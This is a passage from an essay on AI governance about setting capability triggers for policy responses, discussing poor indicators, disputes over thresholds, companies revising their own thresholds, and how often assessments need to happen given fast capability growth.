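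Choosing a good trigger is itself a difficult judgment. In the biosecurity survey, experts estimated a much higher risk of an epidemic if AI could match virologists on a test, yet a later panel's estimate was no higher after a model had done so. Experts may have chosen a poor indicator, or people may have become used to a result that would once have alarmed them. If a government had committed in advance to a response, officials would at least have had to argue openly for abandoning it.

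People can also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred, as they did about Anthropic's threshold even though it included a number. And companies can change the triggers they set for themselves. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because early thresholds may be badly worded or measure the wrong thing. But NASA also had reasons for relaxing its safety criteria when meeting them could have delayed launches, so someone outside the company should review such changes.

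Finally, somebody has to check the triggers often enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with very large effects arrives in the late 2020s. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. AI that could do two-day projects at one annual review could then do sixteen-day projects by the next, and would have passed a trigger set at two-week projects before anyone checked.
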